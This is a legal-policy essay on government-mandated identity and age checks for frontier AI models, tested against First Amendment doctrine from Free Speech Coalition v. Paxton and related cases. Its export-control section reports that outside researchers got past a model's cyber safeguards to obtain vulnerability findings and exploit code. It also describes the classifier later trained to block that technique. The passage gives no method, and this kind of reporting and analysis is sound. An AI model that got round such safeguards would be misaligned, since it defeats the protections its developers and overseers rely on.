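# Age-Verification Tailoring and Mandatory Identity Checks for Frontier AI Models

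## Age checks, identity checks and access to frontier AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use them through websites and apps, and companies use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one firm's software send requests to another firm's model. An email address and a payment card used to be enough to open most accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, now also ask some customers for a government ID and a live photograph. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone.

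A law that made people prove who they are before using such a model would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. Its defenders could cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the June 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, the middle level of First Amendment review, and found the law adequately tailored. No court appears to have decided whether the same test can be used for an AI identity requirement. Much depends on what a given check finds out about a person, which has to be established before any legal test is applied.

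### What a check can establish

Age verification, the most familiar kind of attribute check, checks that a person is above a set age, whether or not the checker learns who the person is. A shop clerk who glances at a driver's license and hands it back has verified the customer's age but will probably forget the name.

An identity check establishes who is asking for access, usually by comparing a government document with a live photograph. An eligibility check establishes whether someone belongs to a group that a rule allows in, such as US nationals, members of a profession, or people not on any sanctions list.

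Eligibility checks often require an identity check, since a company cannot look a customer up on a sanctions list without a name. A passport proves nationality, but an ordinary US driver's license does not, because noncitizens can hold one. A company that inspected every customer's license would learn their names and ages but not which of them are foreign. A rule against foreign users also burdens citizens, who have to show that they are not foreign.

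A passport can prove a person's age, name and nationality at once, which makes the checks easy to confuse. The Texas law concerned only age. A ruling that a state may require proof of age does not by itself settle whether government may require proof of name or nationality.

### Know-your-customer duties

Proposals to identify AI users tend to borrow from know-your-customer (KYC) regulation, which requires firms to identify customers, screen them against lists, keep records, monitor their activity and report anything suspicious. These rules come from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required US banks to keep records and file reports that help investigators trace criminal money, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 also required them to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account.

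KYC has five separable functions, though it is often discussed as a single package. For an AI provider, identifying means tying an account to a particular person or company. Screening means comparing that name with lists of people the provider may not serve. Recording means keeping the document, or at least the result of the check, for some time. Monitoring means watching what the customer does with the model, and reporting means telling the government about it.

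A provider can adopt some banking-style measures, such as identification, recording and monitoring, without the others. It can monitor every request for signs of a cyberattack while knowing only the sender's account number. It can also identify a customer once, delete the identity document and never look at the conversations. A law might therefore require identification and recording but leave monitoring to the company's discretion, which would affect users differently from a full banking regime.

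### What AI providers already require

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an identity check for organizations that use its API. Under the current terms in *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for verification before giving access to certain products, features, models or programs. Some require business verification, which covers a firm's legal name, address, official documents and sometimes a tax number. Others require verification of an individual's identity, or both kinds.

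OpenAI's identity check requires an original, physical, unexpired government ID, issued by a supported country and showing the person's full name, date of birth and portrait. OpenAI may also ask for a selfie. It accepts residence permits and employment authorization cards as well as passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards, so the check is clearly not meant to separate citizens from foreigners. It does not accept scans, photocopies, mobile driver's licenses or digital ID cards. Each person can verify only one account or organization.

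An applicant who fails may get another attempt and keeps any access they already had. OpenAI will not manually override a result or give further details about a decision.

Access to the models' cybersecurity abilities requires a stricter check. Attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions about software flaws, so AI companies make their public models refuse a good deal of legitimate security work. OpenAI relaxes some of those refusals for people it has vetted, through a program it launched as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls Daybreak. The program has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on some models. Users need Red for fewer refusals on the more capable GPT-6 Astra and for access to specialized cyber models, one of which requires further approval.

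According to OpenAI, individuals who want to join must have a paid plan, turn on a set of stronger login protections and register a physical security key before the identity check can begin. Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* that the identity-checking company Persona runs the check, which includes a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI first required existing members to have a security key by September 1, 2026, and later moved the deadline to October 1. Large business customers may instead go through a separate review of the organization.

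Daybreak combines all the kinds of check described above. OpenAI rejects applicants whose documents show that they are under 18, seeks to identify each applicant, and judges whether the request qualifies for the level of access sought. Some safeguards and the usage policies still apply after approval. People who fail the check or live where the program is unavailable can still use ChatGPT with the ordinary restrictions.

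OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected Blue members and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Anthropic also uses Persona, but it asks for identification in different circumstances. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see a prompt when they try to access certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. They need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not accept digital or mobile IDs.

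Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them and can view them when necessary, for example to decide an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems. Anthropic commits not to train models on the data and not to share it further unless valid legal process requires disclosure. That exception matters for any later argument about anonymity because it lets the government obtain a name collected for a private purpose without any new law.

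Users who fail the check get several attempts and can then contact the company through a form. Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman said the ID requirement in its updated privacy policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The check gives those users a way to appeal and avoid outright suspension. Anthropic states no penalty for declining, but a flagged user who declines presumably risks losing the account. That is a greater loss than at OpenAI, where users who refuse mostly go without something extra.

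The clause in Anthropic's privacy policy covers both age and identity. The data can include an image of the identity document and the details printed on it, such as the ID number and date of birth, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. The changes apply only to consumer accounts, not to Anthropic's business plans or developer platform, according to the company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026).

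### What government has proposed

The closest federal precedent for KYC in the AI industry is a cloud computing rule that the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed in January 2024. It would require US providers of infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of their foreign customers. These providers rent out processing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The proposal was based mainly on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rented American servers. A 2023 order on AI added a concern about foreign customers who train large models.

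Each provider would have to write a customer identification program. The law firm Fenwick, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, compared these requirements to financial industry regulation. Providers would collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to access the account, according to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*. For a corporate customer, they would have to identify the person who owns or controls it. They would also keep records, certify their compliance to the Commerce Department every year and decide in advance when to refuse or close the account of someone they could not verify.

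The plan also included monitoring and reporting. Companies would have to tell the government when foreign persons used their services to train large AI models that might assist malicious cyber activity, as the law firm Baker Botts explained in *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The proposal covered screening in less detail, but VOVE ID cites a law firm's view that the Treasury's sanctions office would expect providers to check the collected names against its lists.

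VOVE ID, which sells identity-verification software, interprets the proposal as covering many companies that only offer access to a model over an API. That interpretation is doubtful for an ordinary chatbot, because the definition covers services on which a customer can deploy and run software that is not predefined, and a person typing questions into Claude or ChatGPT is not obviously doing that. The proposal also applies only to foreign customers, although a provider would need some way to determine who is foreign.

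AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted. VOVE ID reported that the rule was still unfinished in May 2026, two years after the public comment period closed.

Congress has paid more attention to age. The Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act, sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. K-12 Dive reported that it would also require age verification for all AI chatbot users, including adults. Companies would face criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offense if, for example, their chatbots had sexually explicit conversations with a minor.

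The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The vote was 22 to 0, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children*. On August 3, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as introduced, with no vote by either chamber.

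The GUARD Act requires proof of age, but the way users prove it could come close to an identity check. Companies would have to use a "reasonable age verification" system and repeat the check over time, and users might have to produce ID, biometric data or financial information, according to The Record. Civil liberties groups objected that the bill's broad language could keep children from using chatbots for homework. For adults, it matters in practice whether the company ends up with a yes-or-no answer about their age or a copy of their passport.

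On June 29, 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which requires telling minors that a chatbot is an AI system. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals in August, some covering chatbots, setting up a conflict with the House package.

None of the bills on AI developers in Steptoe's selective list would require a company to identify the users of a frontier model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, perhaps comes closest. It would require companies to be able to cut off an account, user or pattern of use that poses certain risks, but a company can do that without knowing whose account it is. The FRONTIER Act, also a House bill, would regulate developers directly, through published safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

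Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, targets foreign companies that copy US models by collecting the models' answers and training on them, a practice known as distillation. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on April 22, 2026. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the bill would direct the government to identify, punish and deter those responsible. Identifying offenders after an investigation is different from requiring every customer to show ID.

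### The June 2026 export-control directive

The executive branch took the most forceful federal action on access to frontier models within days of introducing a voluntary review policy. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government certain advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days. The law firm HSF Kramer pointed out in *License to model* (2026) that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

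Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, a week later, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access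 to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic suspended both models for all users worldwide because, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Americans lost access too, although the directive did not cover them. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a license. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China. The breadth of this letter, which covered every foreign national anywhere, had no precedent,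 as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown described two legal grounds stated in the letter. One is a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

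Mayer Brown found both uses novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. A court could decide the case on that ground without considering the First Amendment objection.

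During the suspension, Anthropic tested how much the bypass had exposed. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. But if the comparison is right, a person shut out of Fable 5 could have obtained the same output from another model.

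Anthropic and the government worked out a technical remedy. Fable 5 already relied on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic leaves a margin for error by setting them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well, so someone who gets past a classifier often obtains only harmless answers. The company trained a new classifier to detect the reported technique, and it blocks over 99% of attempts. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

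The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others. Still, the classifier applies equally to all users without requiring their names.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Some web pages say it returned on June 18 on the condition of compulsory ID checks. Anthropic's account contradicts that date and mentions no identity requirement among the changes that preceded the return.

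Anthropic published its new privacy policy on June 8, with effect from July 8, as PPC Land reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026). HSF Kramer presumed that Anthropic had updated the policy to comply with the directive, but the directive arrived four days after the policy was published. The company's help page on identity verification also predates the directive.

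Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). He also acknowledged that no interagency review had taken place but said none was necessary, S&P Global (2026) reported.

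Companies have reason to prepare for another such order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. An order can push companies toward identity checks without mentioning them, because a company that can sort its users by nationality need not cut off all of them.

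### Three model rules

No existing statute squarely raises the constitutional question. Three hypothetical rules, each close to something companies or officials have already tried or proposed, provide specific terms for testing it.

Under the **general ID rule**, every user of a frontier model must show government ID, whatever they use it for, and the provider must keep the record and disclose it to the government on lawful request. The rule takes identification and record-keeping from KYC and adds disclosure on request, but it doesn't require providers to screen users against lists or monitor conversations. It is much broader than the 2024 cloud proposal, which covered only foreign customers of computing infrastructure.

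Under the **high-risk tier rule**, only users who want cyber or biology safeguards relaxed must show government ID. Everyone else can use the same models with the usual safeguards, without identifying themselves. OpenAI's Daybreak already works roughly like this for cybersecurity, but the company chose the condition itself rather than having a legislature impose it.

The **credential rule** has the same coverage as the general ID rule, but users could satisfy it with a privacy-preserving credential, a digitally signed attestation that lets the holder prove one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing the other information in it. They would not have to give the provider a name or a copy of a passport. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently accepts even an ordinary digital ID in its identity checks, so both would have to change their procedures to comply.

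## The adequate-tailoring test in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

A court reviewing any of these rules would first have to decide how closely to examine it. American judges use three levels of scrutiny in free-speech cases, and the level determines how much the government has to show to justify the rule.

### The levels of scrutiny

Rational-basis review is the minimum standard for all legislation. A law survives if anyone can conceive of facts that would make it reasonable, even if the legislature did not have those facts in mind. Judges apply this standard to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as fraud, defamation and obscenity, and those laws nearly always survive.

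Intermediate scrutiny applies mostly to laws that burden protected speech for reasons unrelated to its content. For example, a city that limits the volume at outdoor concerts burdens a band regardless of what it sings. Under this test, the government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Strict scrutiny applies to laws that target speech because of its content. The government must show a compelling interest and prove that it has chosen the least restrictive means of serving it, meaning that no equally effective measure would burden less speech. Few laws survive this test. In his majority opinion in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas counted only one First Amendment case in which the Supreme Court had held that strict scrutiny applied and that the law satisfied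 it. That case concerned a ban on material support for foreign terrorist organizations.

Each court applied a different standard to the Texas law. The federal district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law 6–3, reasoning that a state may keep children from material that is obscene for them and that the burden on adults is a side effect.

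### Texas H.B. 1181

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1181*, passed in 2023, covers companies that knowingly and intentionally publish a website on which more than one-third of the material is "sexual material harmful to minors". The definition adapts the legal test for obscenity, covering material that, judged with respect to minors, appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Adults have a constitutional right to see much of this material. The statute does not specify how to measure the one-third, which could be a share of pages, files or hours of video.

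A covered site must check that each visitor is at least 18, either itself or through another company. It can accept digital identification or use a commercial system that checks government-issued ID or "transactional data", which includes mortgage, education and employment records. Texas had not yet issued its own digital ID, so the Supreme Court considered only the two commercial methods.

A site that operates without age checks risks a civil penalty of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in as a result. The Texas attorney general enforces the law. The law also bars the site, and any company it hires, from retaining identifying information about a visitor, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each instance. The general ID rule would instead require the provider to keep the record.

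The Texas law exempts bona fide news and does not hold search engines, internet service providers or cloud companies liable merely for giving access to someone else's material. It also required sites to display health warnings, including one that pornography "weakens brain function". The district court held those warnings unconstitutional, and no one asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*. By June 2025, at least 21 other states had similar age-check laws.

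Texas has since extended its law to some AI tools. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, which cleared both houses a month before the Supreme Court ruled, requires the same age checks for publicly available tools that create sexual material harmful to minors, including images of recognizable people. The bill's wording now appears in the section on verification methods in FindLaw's *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code*. A provider is exempt if its terms prohibit such material and it takes technical steps to limit it, such as filtering the tool's output. The 2023 law has no comparable exemption for pornography sites.

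### The conditions and where they came from

The Supreme Court set out the test on page 496 of the official report. A law survives intermediate scrutiny if it meets these conditions:

- It advances an important government interest that is unrelated to suppressing speech.
- The government would achieve that interest less effectively without the law.
- The law does not burden substantially more speech than is necessary to further the interest.

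A law is adequately tailored if it meets both the effectiveness and burden conditions. Effectiveness is easier for a government to show, because the law is compared with having no law at all. A law that keeps out some children who would otherwise get in meets this condition, even if a different law would have kept out more. The burden condition is harder to meet, though the word "substantially" allows a legislature to burden somewhat more speech than it needs to.

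The tailoring requirement was once worded more strictly. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld David Paul O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft registration certificate in protest against the Vietnam War, because the government needed the certificates intact for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of the war. Chief Justice Earl Warren listed four requirements for laws that incidentally restrict speech. Such a law must fall within the government's constitutional power, further an important or substantial interest, and rest on an interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and its incidental restriction on speech must be "no greater than is essential" to that interest. Read literally, the last requirement comes close to demanding the least restrictive means.

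The Court rejected that reading in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a case about a city's rules for sound amplification at concerts. It held that a content-neutral rule need not be the least restrictive means. The government had to show only that it would achieve its interest less effectively without the rule, a standard the Court took from a 1985 decision about a man barred from a military base. But a rule still fails if a substantial portion of its burden on speech does not advance the government's goal.

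The rest of the test comes from two decisions in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, a case about a federal requirement that cable systems carry local television stations. In 1994 the Court confirmed that intermediate scrutiny is the usual standard for content-neutral laws, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions. In 1997 the Court combined the important-interest requirement and the limit on excess burden into the sentence that judges now quote.

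In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court combined the *Ward* and *Turner* language when it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose the US market. The Court reused that statement of tailoring in *Paxton*. *TikTok* also shows how little proof of future harm the government may need. The company argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data. The Court answered that the government's prediction had to be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and that judges should give it particular respect where national security was involved. Much of the case for identifying AI users also rests on forecasts of what someone might do with a model, so a government defending an identification law would want the same deference.

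### How the Court applied the test to Texas

Nobody disputed the state's interest. The Supreme Court called the protection of children from sexual content important, "even compelling".

On effectiveness, the Court relied on its 1968 decision in *Ginsberg v. New York*, in which a shopkeeper had sold pornographic magazines to a 16-year-old when the minimum age was 17. A clerk can rarely tell those ages apart by sight, so a seller with no duty to check could plead ignorance. A website operator cannot see the customer, so without proof of age even an obviously underage child could get in undetected.

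The Court found the burden on adults modest because the permitted methods were familiar. Online gambling, alcohol and tobacco sellers and car rental companies already used them. A trial court had found in 1999 that users of tens of thousands of pornographic sites proved their age by sending a copy of a passport or driver's license to an outside verification service. The Court held that requiring an established practice was well within Texas's discretion.

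The challengers proposed that Texas either encourage parents to install filters on their children's devices or make internet providers block adult content unless a household asked for it. Thomas assumed for the sake of argument that these alternatives would work at least as well as age checks, but he upheld the law anyway. Under *Ward*, a regulation is not invalid just because a court can think of a measure that restricts less speech. The law survived because Texas would protect children less effectively without it and because no substantial portion of the burden on adults was wasted. The opinion does not elaborate on waste, but presumably the burden is not wasted because a site has to check every visitor to tell which ones are children.

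The challengers also argued that the law was underinclusive, meaning that it did not cover other sources of the same harm. A teenager turned away from a covered site could find similar material through a search engine or on social media. The Court, quoting *TikTok*, replied that the First Amendment has no freestanding rule against underinclusiveness and that a state may deal with a problem in stages. It also found the gaps reasonable. A social media site falls outside the law only if no more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors, and Texas could conclude that sites with a higher proportion are worse for children. Search engines have less control over the pages they link to.

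Gaps in a law's coverage can still be evidence that the government has a motive other than the one it claims. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court distinguished an earlier case in which a state had singled out video games without a persuasive reason, which raised serious doubts about whether it was pursuing its stated interest. A legislature that leaves out an obvious source of the harm therefore needs an explanation, though a fairly ordinary one is enough.

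The challengers' most practical objection was privacy. An adult may not want a pornography site to have a copy of his driver's license, and some adults will stay away for that reason. Thomas answered that users give their information only to the site or the company it hires, and that both have "every incentive" to reassure them. He wrote that pornography has always carried a stigma, and that the Supreme Court had never treated this as a reason to exempt the industry from valid regulation. He compared these users to library patrons who must ask a librarian to unblock a website, a situation in which a plurality of justices had rejected the risk of embarrassment as an objection in 2003. He added that some sites had required proof of age for decades, so the deterrent could not be an "insurmountable obstacle".

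This is the weakest part of the opinion. A company with a strong incentive to protect its records can still lose them to a hacker or have to surrender them under a court order. Many people may also give up on a site because of an obstacle they could have overcome. The majority could have given a firmer answer by citing the ban on retaining identifying information, but it did not mention the ban. A future court could therefore treat the ban either as part of what made the Texas burden modest or as unnecessary to the result.

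In footnote 14, the Court addressed the challengers' claim that the law ruled out biometric methods such as face scans, which they considered less of a threat to privacy. Texas said that the law allowed them. The Court declined to settle the disagreement because Texas did not have to adopt the least restrictive means. It was enough that checking government ID and transactional data was a legitimate choice that did not impose "excessive burdens on users". A legislature may thus require an older method when a more private one exists, as long as the older method's burden is not excessive. The Court did not specify what level of burden would be excessive.

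The majority also did not decide whether a site must check visitors who want to see only its nonsexual pages, or whether the law covers material that would be obscene for a toddler but not for a 17-year-old. Because the challengers had attacked the statute as a whole, they had to show that its unconstitutional applications were substantially disproportionate to its lawful ones. Individual sites or users could still challenge the law as it applies to them.

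### What the test rules out

Thomas described intermediate scrutiny as "deferential but not toothless". His example came from the oral argument, where Texas conceded that it could not require an affidavit from the visitor's biological parent as proof of age. The Supreme Court called such a requirement exactly the kind of manipulation that courts can catch under intermediate scrutiny but not under rational-basis review.

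The affidavit rule would serve the same interest as the real law and would keep children out, but it would also burden adults. Those whose parents are dead, estranged or unknown could not comply, and most others would rather not ask. An ordinary ID check would also prove that they are adults, and would burden them far less. Thomas did not spell out this reasoning, and his example was hypothetical, so it does not bind later courts. But it does show that intermediate scrutiny still involves some comparison with less burdensome methods. When a method is onerous enough, a court can infer that the state wants to keep adults out too.

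### Justice Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Texas had a compelling interest and that children have no right to see the material. But she argued that the Court should have applied strict scrutiny, because the law defines speech by its content and burdens adults before they can see material they are entitled to see. The Court had applied strict scrutiny to four similar laws between 1989 and 2004, two of them about the internet. The *Harvard Law Review*, in *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, likewise concluded that the majority had departed from clear precedent, although it expected the decision to have limited impact.

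Kagan disagreed that an online check is like showing ID at the door of a club, because an online visitor gives information about himself and his viewing habits to an operator who might sell it, be hacked or receive a subpoena. The checks also cost sites at least $40,000 per 100,000 verifications, according to the district court, and one major operator had already left Texas.

To show that a burden can be as suspect as a ban, she imagined laws about speech concerning the Supreme Court. A legislature might forbid such speech, tax it at $20 a time, confine it to Tuesdays and Thursdays, or require identification to read a website about the Court. All of these laws would face strict scrutiny. The last example is close to an identity check for access to general information, although it targets one topic and a rule for all uses of an AI model would not.

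The majority and the dissent also disagreed about how many laws would fail strict scrutiny. Thomas wrote that strict scrutiny can protect speech only if it is almost always fatal, so applying it here would threaten even the traditional ID check in a shop. Kagan thought a carefully written age-check law had a real chance of surviving. If filters proved much less effective than age checks, they would be irrelevant, and a court would ask only whether another equally effective form of age verification burdened adults less. Advances in technology could help the state. The Congressional Research Service observed that online age checks did not appear to be the least restrictive means when the Court decided the two internet cases in 1997 and 2004.

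Justice Kagan's central question in dissent was whether Texas could protect children just as well while interfering less with adults. She would have upheld the law only if it could not. She pointed out that the law survives the majority's test even if Texas resolves every open question in the law in the most burdensome way. Under that reading, an adult would have to show government ID to view a page suitable for children because a third of the site is obscene for two-year-olds.

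### Device filters under both standards

A hypothetical example illustrates the practical difference. Suppose 100 children would otherwise reach a covered site, and age checks would stop 60 of them. Suppose state-promoted filters on family devices would also stop 60, without requiring any adult to show ID.

The age-check law fails strict scrutiny because an equally effective alternative burdens less speech, but it survives intermediate scrutiny as *Paxton* applied it because more children would reach the site without the law. The filter program that Texas could have adopted does not change that comparison. Filters that parents have already installed do, because they reduce the number of children the law can stop.

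If filters stopped only 30, they would no longer cause the law to fail strict scrutiny, because they would be only half as effective as the law. If filters were the only alternative, the result would be the same under both standards.

Perhaps nobody knows how many children each measure would stop. Under strict scrutiny, the government bears the burden of proof, so it loses if it cannot show that filters are less effective than the law. This is roughly why the Court left a federal age-check law blocked in 2004. In *Paxton*, the uncertainty did not hurt Texas's case because the majority was willing to assume that filters were better. The choice of standard therefore matters most when an alternative is about as good as the law or when the evidence is poor.

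### When intermediate scrutiny defeated a law

Eleven years earlier, the Court had struck down a law under the same standard. In *McCullen v. Coakley*, Chief Justice John Roberts (2014) considered a Massachusetts law that made it a crime to stand on a public sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance or driveway. The law exempted clinic staff and people going in or just passing by. Eleanor McCullen and others used to approach women there to try to talk them out of having abortions. Now they had to raise their voices from behind a painted line. One of them estimated that she had had about 100 successful conversations before the zones and none since.

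The state wanted to protect public safety and keep the entrances clear. Roberts accepted those interests, found that the law did not depend on what anyone said, and applied intermediate scrutiny. The law failed because it burdened substantially more speech than necessary. Massachusetts already had a law against obstructing clinic entrances, and it could also copy a federal law against intimidating patients or a New York City ordinance against following and harassing people near a clinic. It could seek injunctions against people who caused trouble, or let the police order a crowd to disperse.

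Massachusetts replied that it had tried other approaches without success. But its lawyers could not name any prosecution under the existing laws in at least 17 years, and the last injunctions they cited dated from the 1990s. The evidence of crowding came mainly from one clinic in Boston on Saturday mornings, yet the zones applied to clinics across the state. A police captain testified that fixed zones would make his officers' job much easier. Roberts did not doubt it, but held that the government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier".

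All nine justices agreed that the law was unconstitutional, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McCullen v. Coakley* notes, but only five signed the opinion with this reasoning. Thomas instead joined a concurrence in which Justice Antonin Scalia rejected intermediate scrutiny for the buffer zones, according to the ABA Journal's *35-foot buffer zone for abortion-clinic protests violates First Amendment, SCOTUS rules*.

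Roberts required Massachusetts to show that less burdensome measures would fail. That is hard to reconcile with Thomas's later willingness to assume that the alternatives were just as good and still let Texas leave filters untried. Thomas did not explain the difference in *Paxton*, where he cited *McCullen* only for the definition of strict scrutiny. The Court did not overrule *McCullen*, and Roberts joined the *Paxton* majority, so he presumably saw no contradiction.

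The facts partly reconcile the two cases. Massachusetts closed part of a public sidewalk, a place with special First Amendment protection, and cut off the quiet conversations the speakers depended on. In Texas, adults could still see everything after proving their age. An alternative can spare "substantially" more speech only if the law burdens a lot of speech to begin with, and the majority did not think the Texas law did.

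The buffer zones also imposed more unnecessary burden. They kept away peaceful people at clinics with no record of obstruction, even though the police could already recognize the troublemakers, whereas a website has no such knowledge of its visitors. Massachusetts was also the only state with such a law, which made Roberts suspect that it had passed over other options too readily. Texas could point to similar laws in many other states and a long practice of checking ages in shops.

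A government can also prepare for the *McCullen* objection by trying other measures first. The Carolina Journal's *Supreme Court upholds federal TikTok ban taking effect Sunday* reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing only for himself in *TikTok*, found the law appropriately tailored partly because officials had spent years negotiating with the company over alternatives before concluding that none would work. Texas won in *Paxton* without a comparable history of failed attempts.

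*McCullen* therefore remains good law, but its reach after *Paxton* is uncertain. It probably applies with most force where a rule burdens speech heavily, many of the people burdened have nothing to do with the harm, and officials could find the wrongdoers some other way. Opponents of a broad identity requirement would argue that it fits that description, and its defenders would describe it as another modest condition of access.

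## When an identity check on AI users raises a First Amendment question

A court would reach that argument only if the First Amendment applied. For it to apply, the government, rather than a private company acting on its own, must be responsible for the identity check, and the check must burden speech that the Constitution protects. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have adopted their current checks voluntarily. The general ID rule would come from government, so the dispute would be over whether it burdens protected speech.

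### Company policy, law and official pressure

A company can require a passport from every customer without violating the First Amendment, although the customer may have a claim under contract, privacy or consumer law. In a 2019 case about a public-access television channel in Manhattan, the Supreme Court said that a private body counts as the government only in a few circumstances. It might do a job that traditionally only government has done, act jointly with the government, or act under government compulsion. Selling access to a chatbot is not a traditional government job, so users would have to show joint action or compulsion.

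When a statute or binding order restricts access to an AI model, users can easily show that the government caused their loss of access. The June 2026 directive, for example, compelled Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Americans who lost access have a slightly less clear case, but they could reasonably argue that the order caused their loss too, since Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

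It is harder to classify a check that a company adopts after officials ask, hint or bargain. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission on youth morality, which had no power to ban anything, sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. In its notices, the commission thanked the distributor in advance for his "cooperation", usually mentioned its duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions, and told him that the local police had the lists too. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. One wholesaler received at least 35 notices and pulled the listed books from the shops. The state argued that the wholesaler had been free to ignore the notices, but the Court found that his compliance was not voluntary and held the commission's activities unconstitutional.

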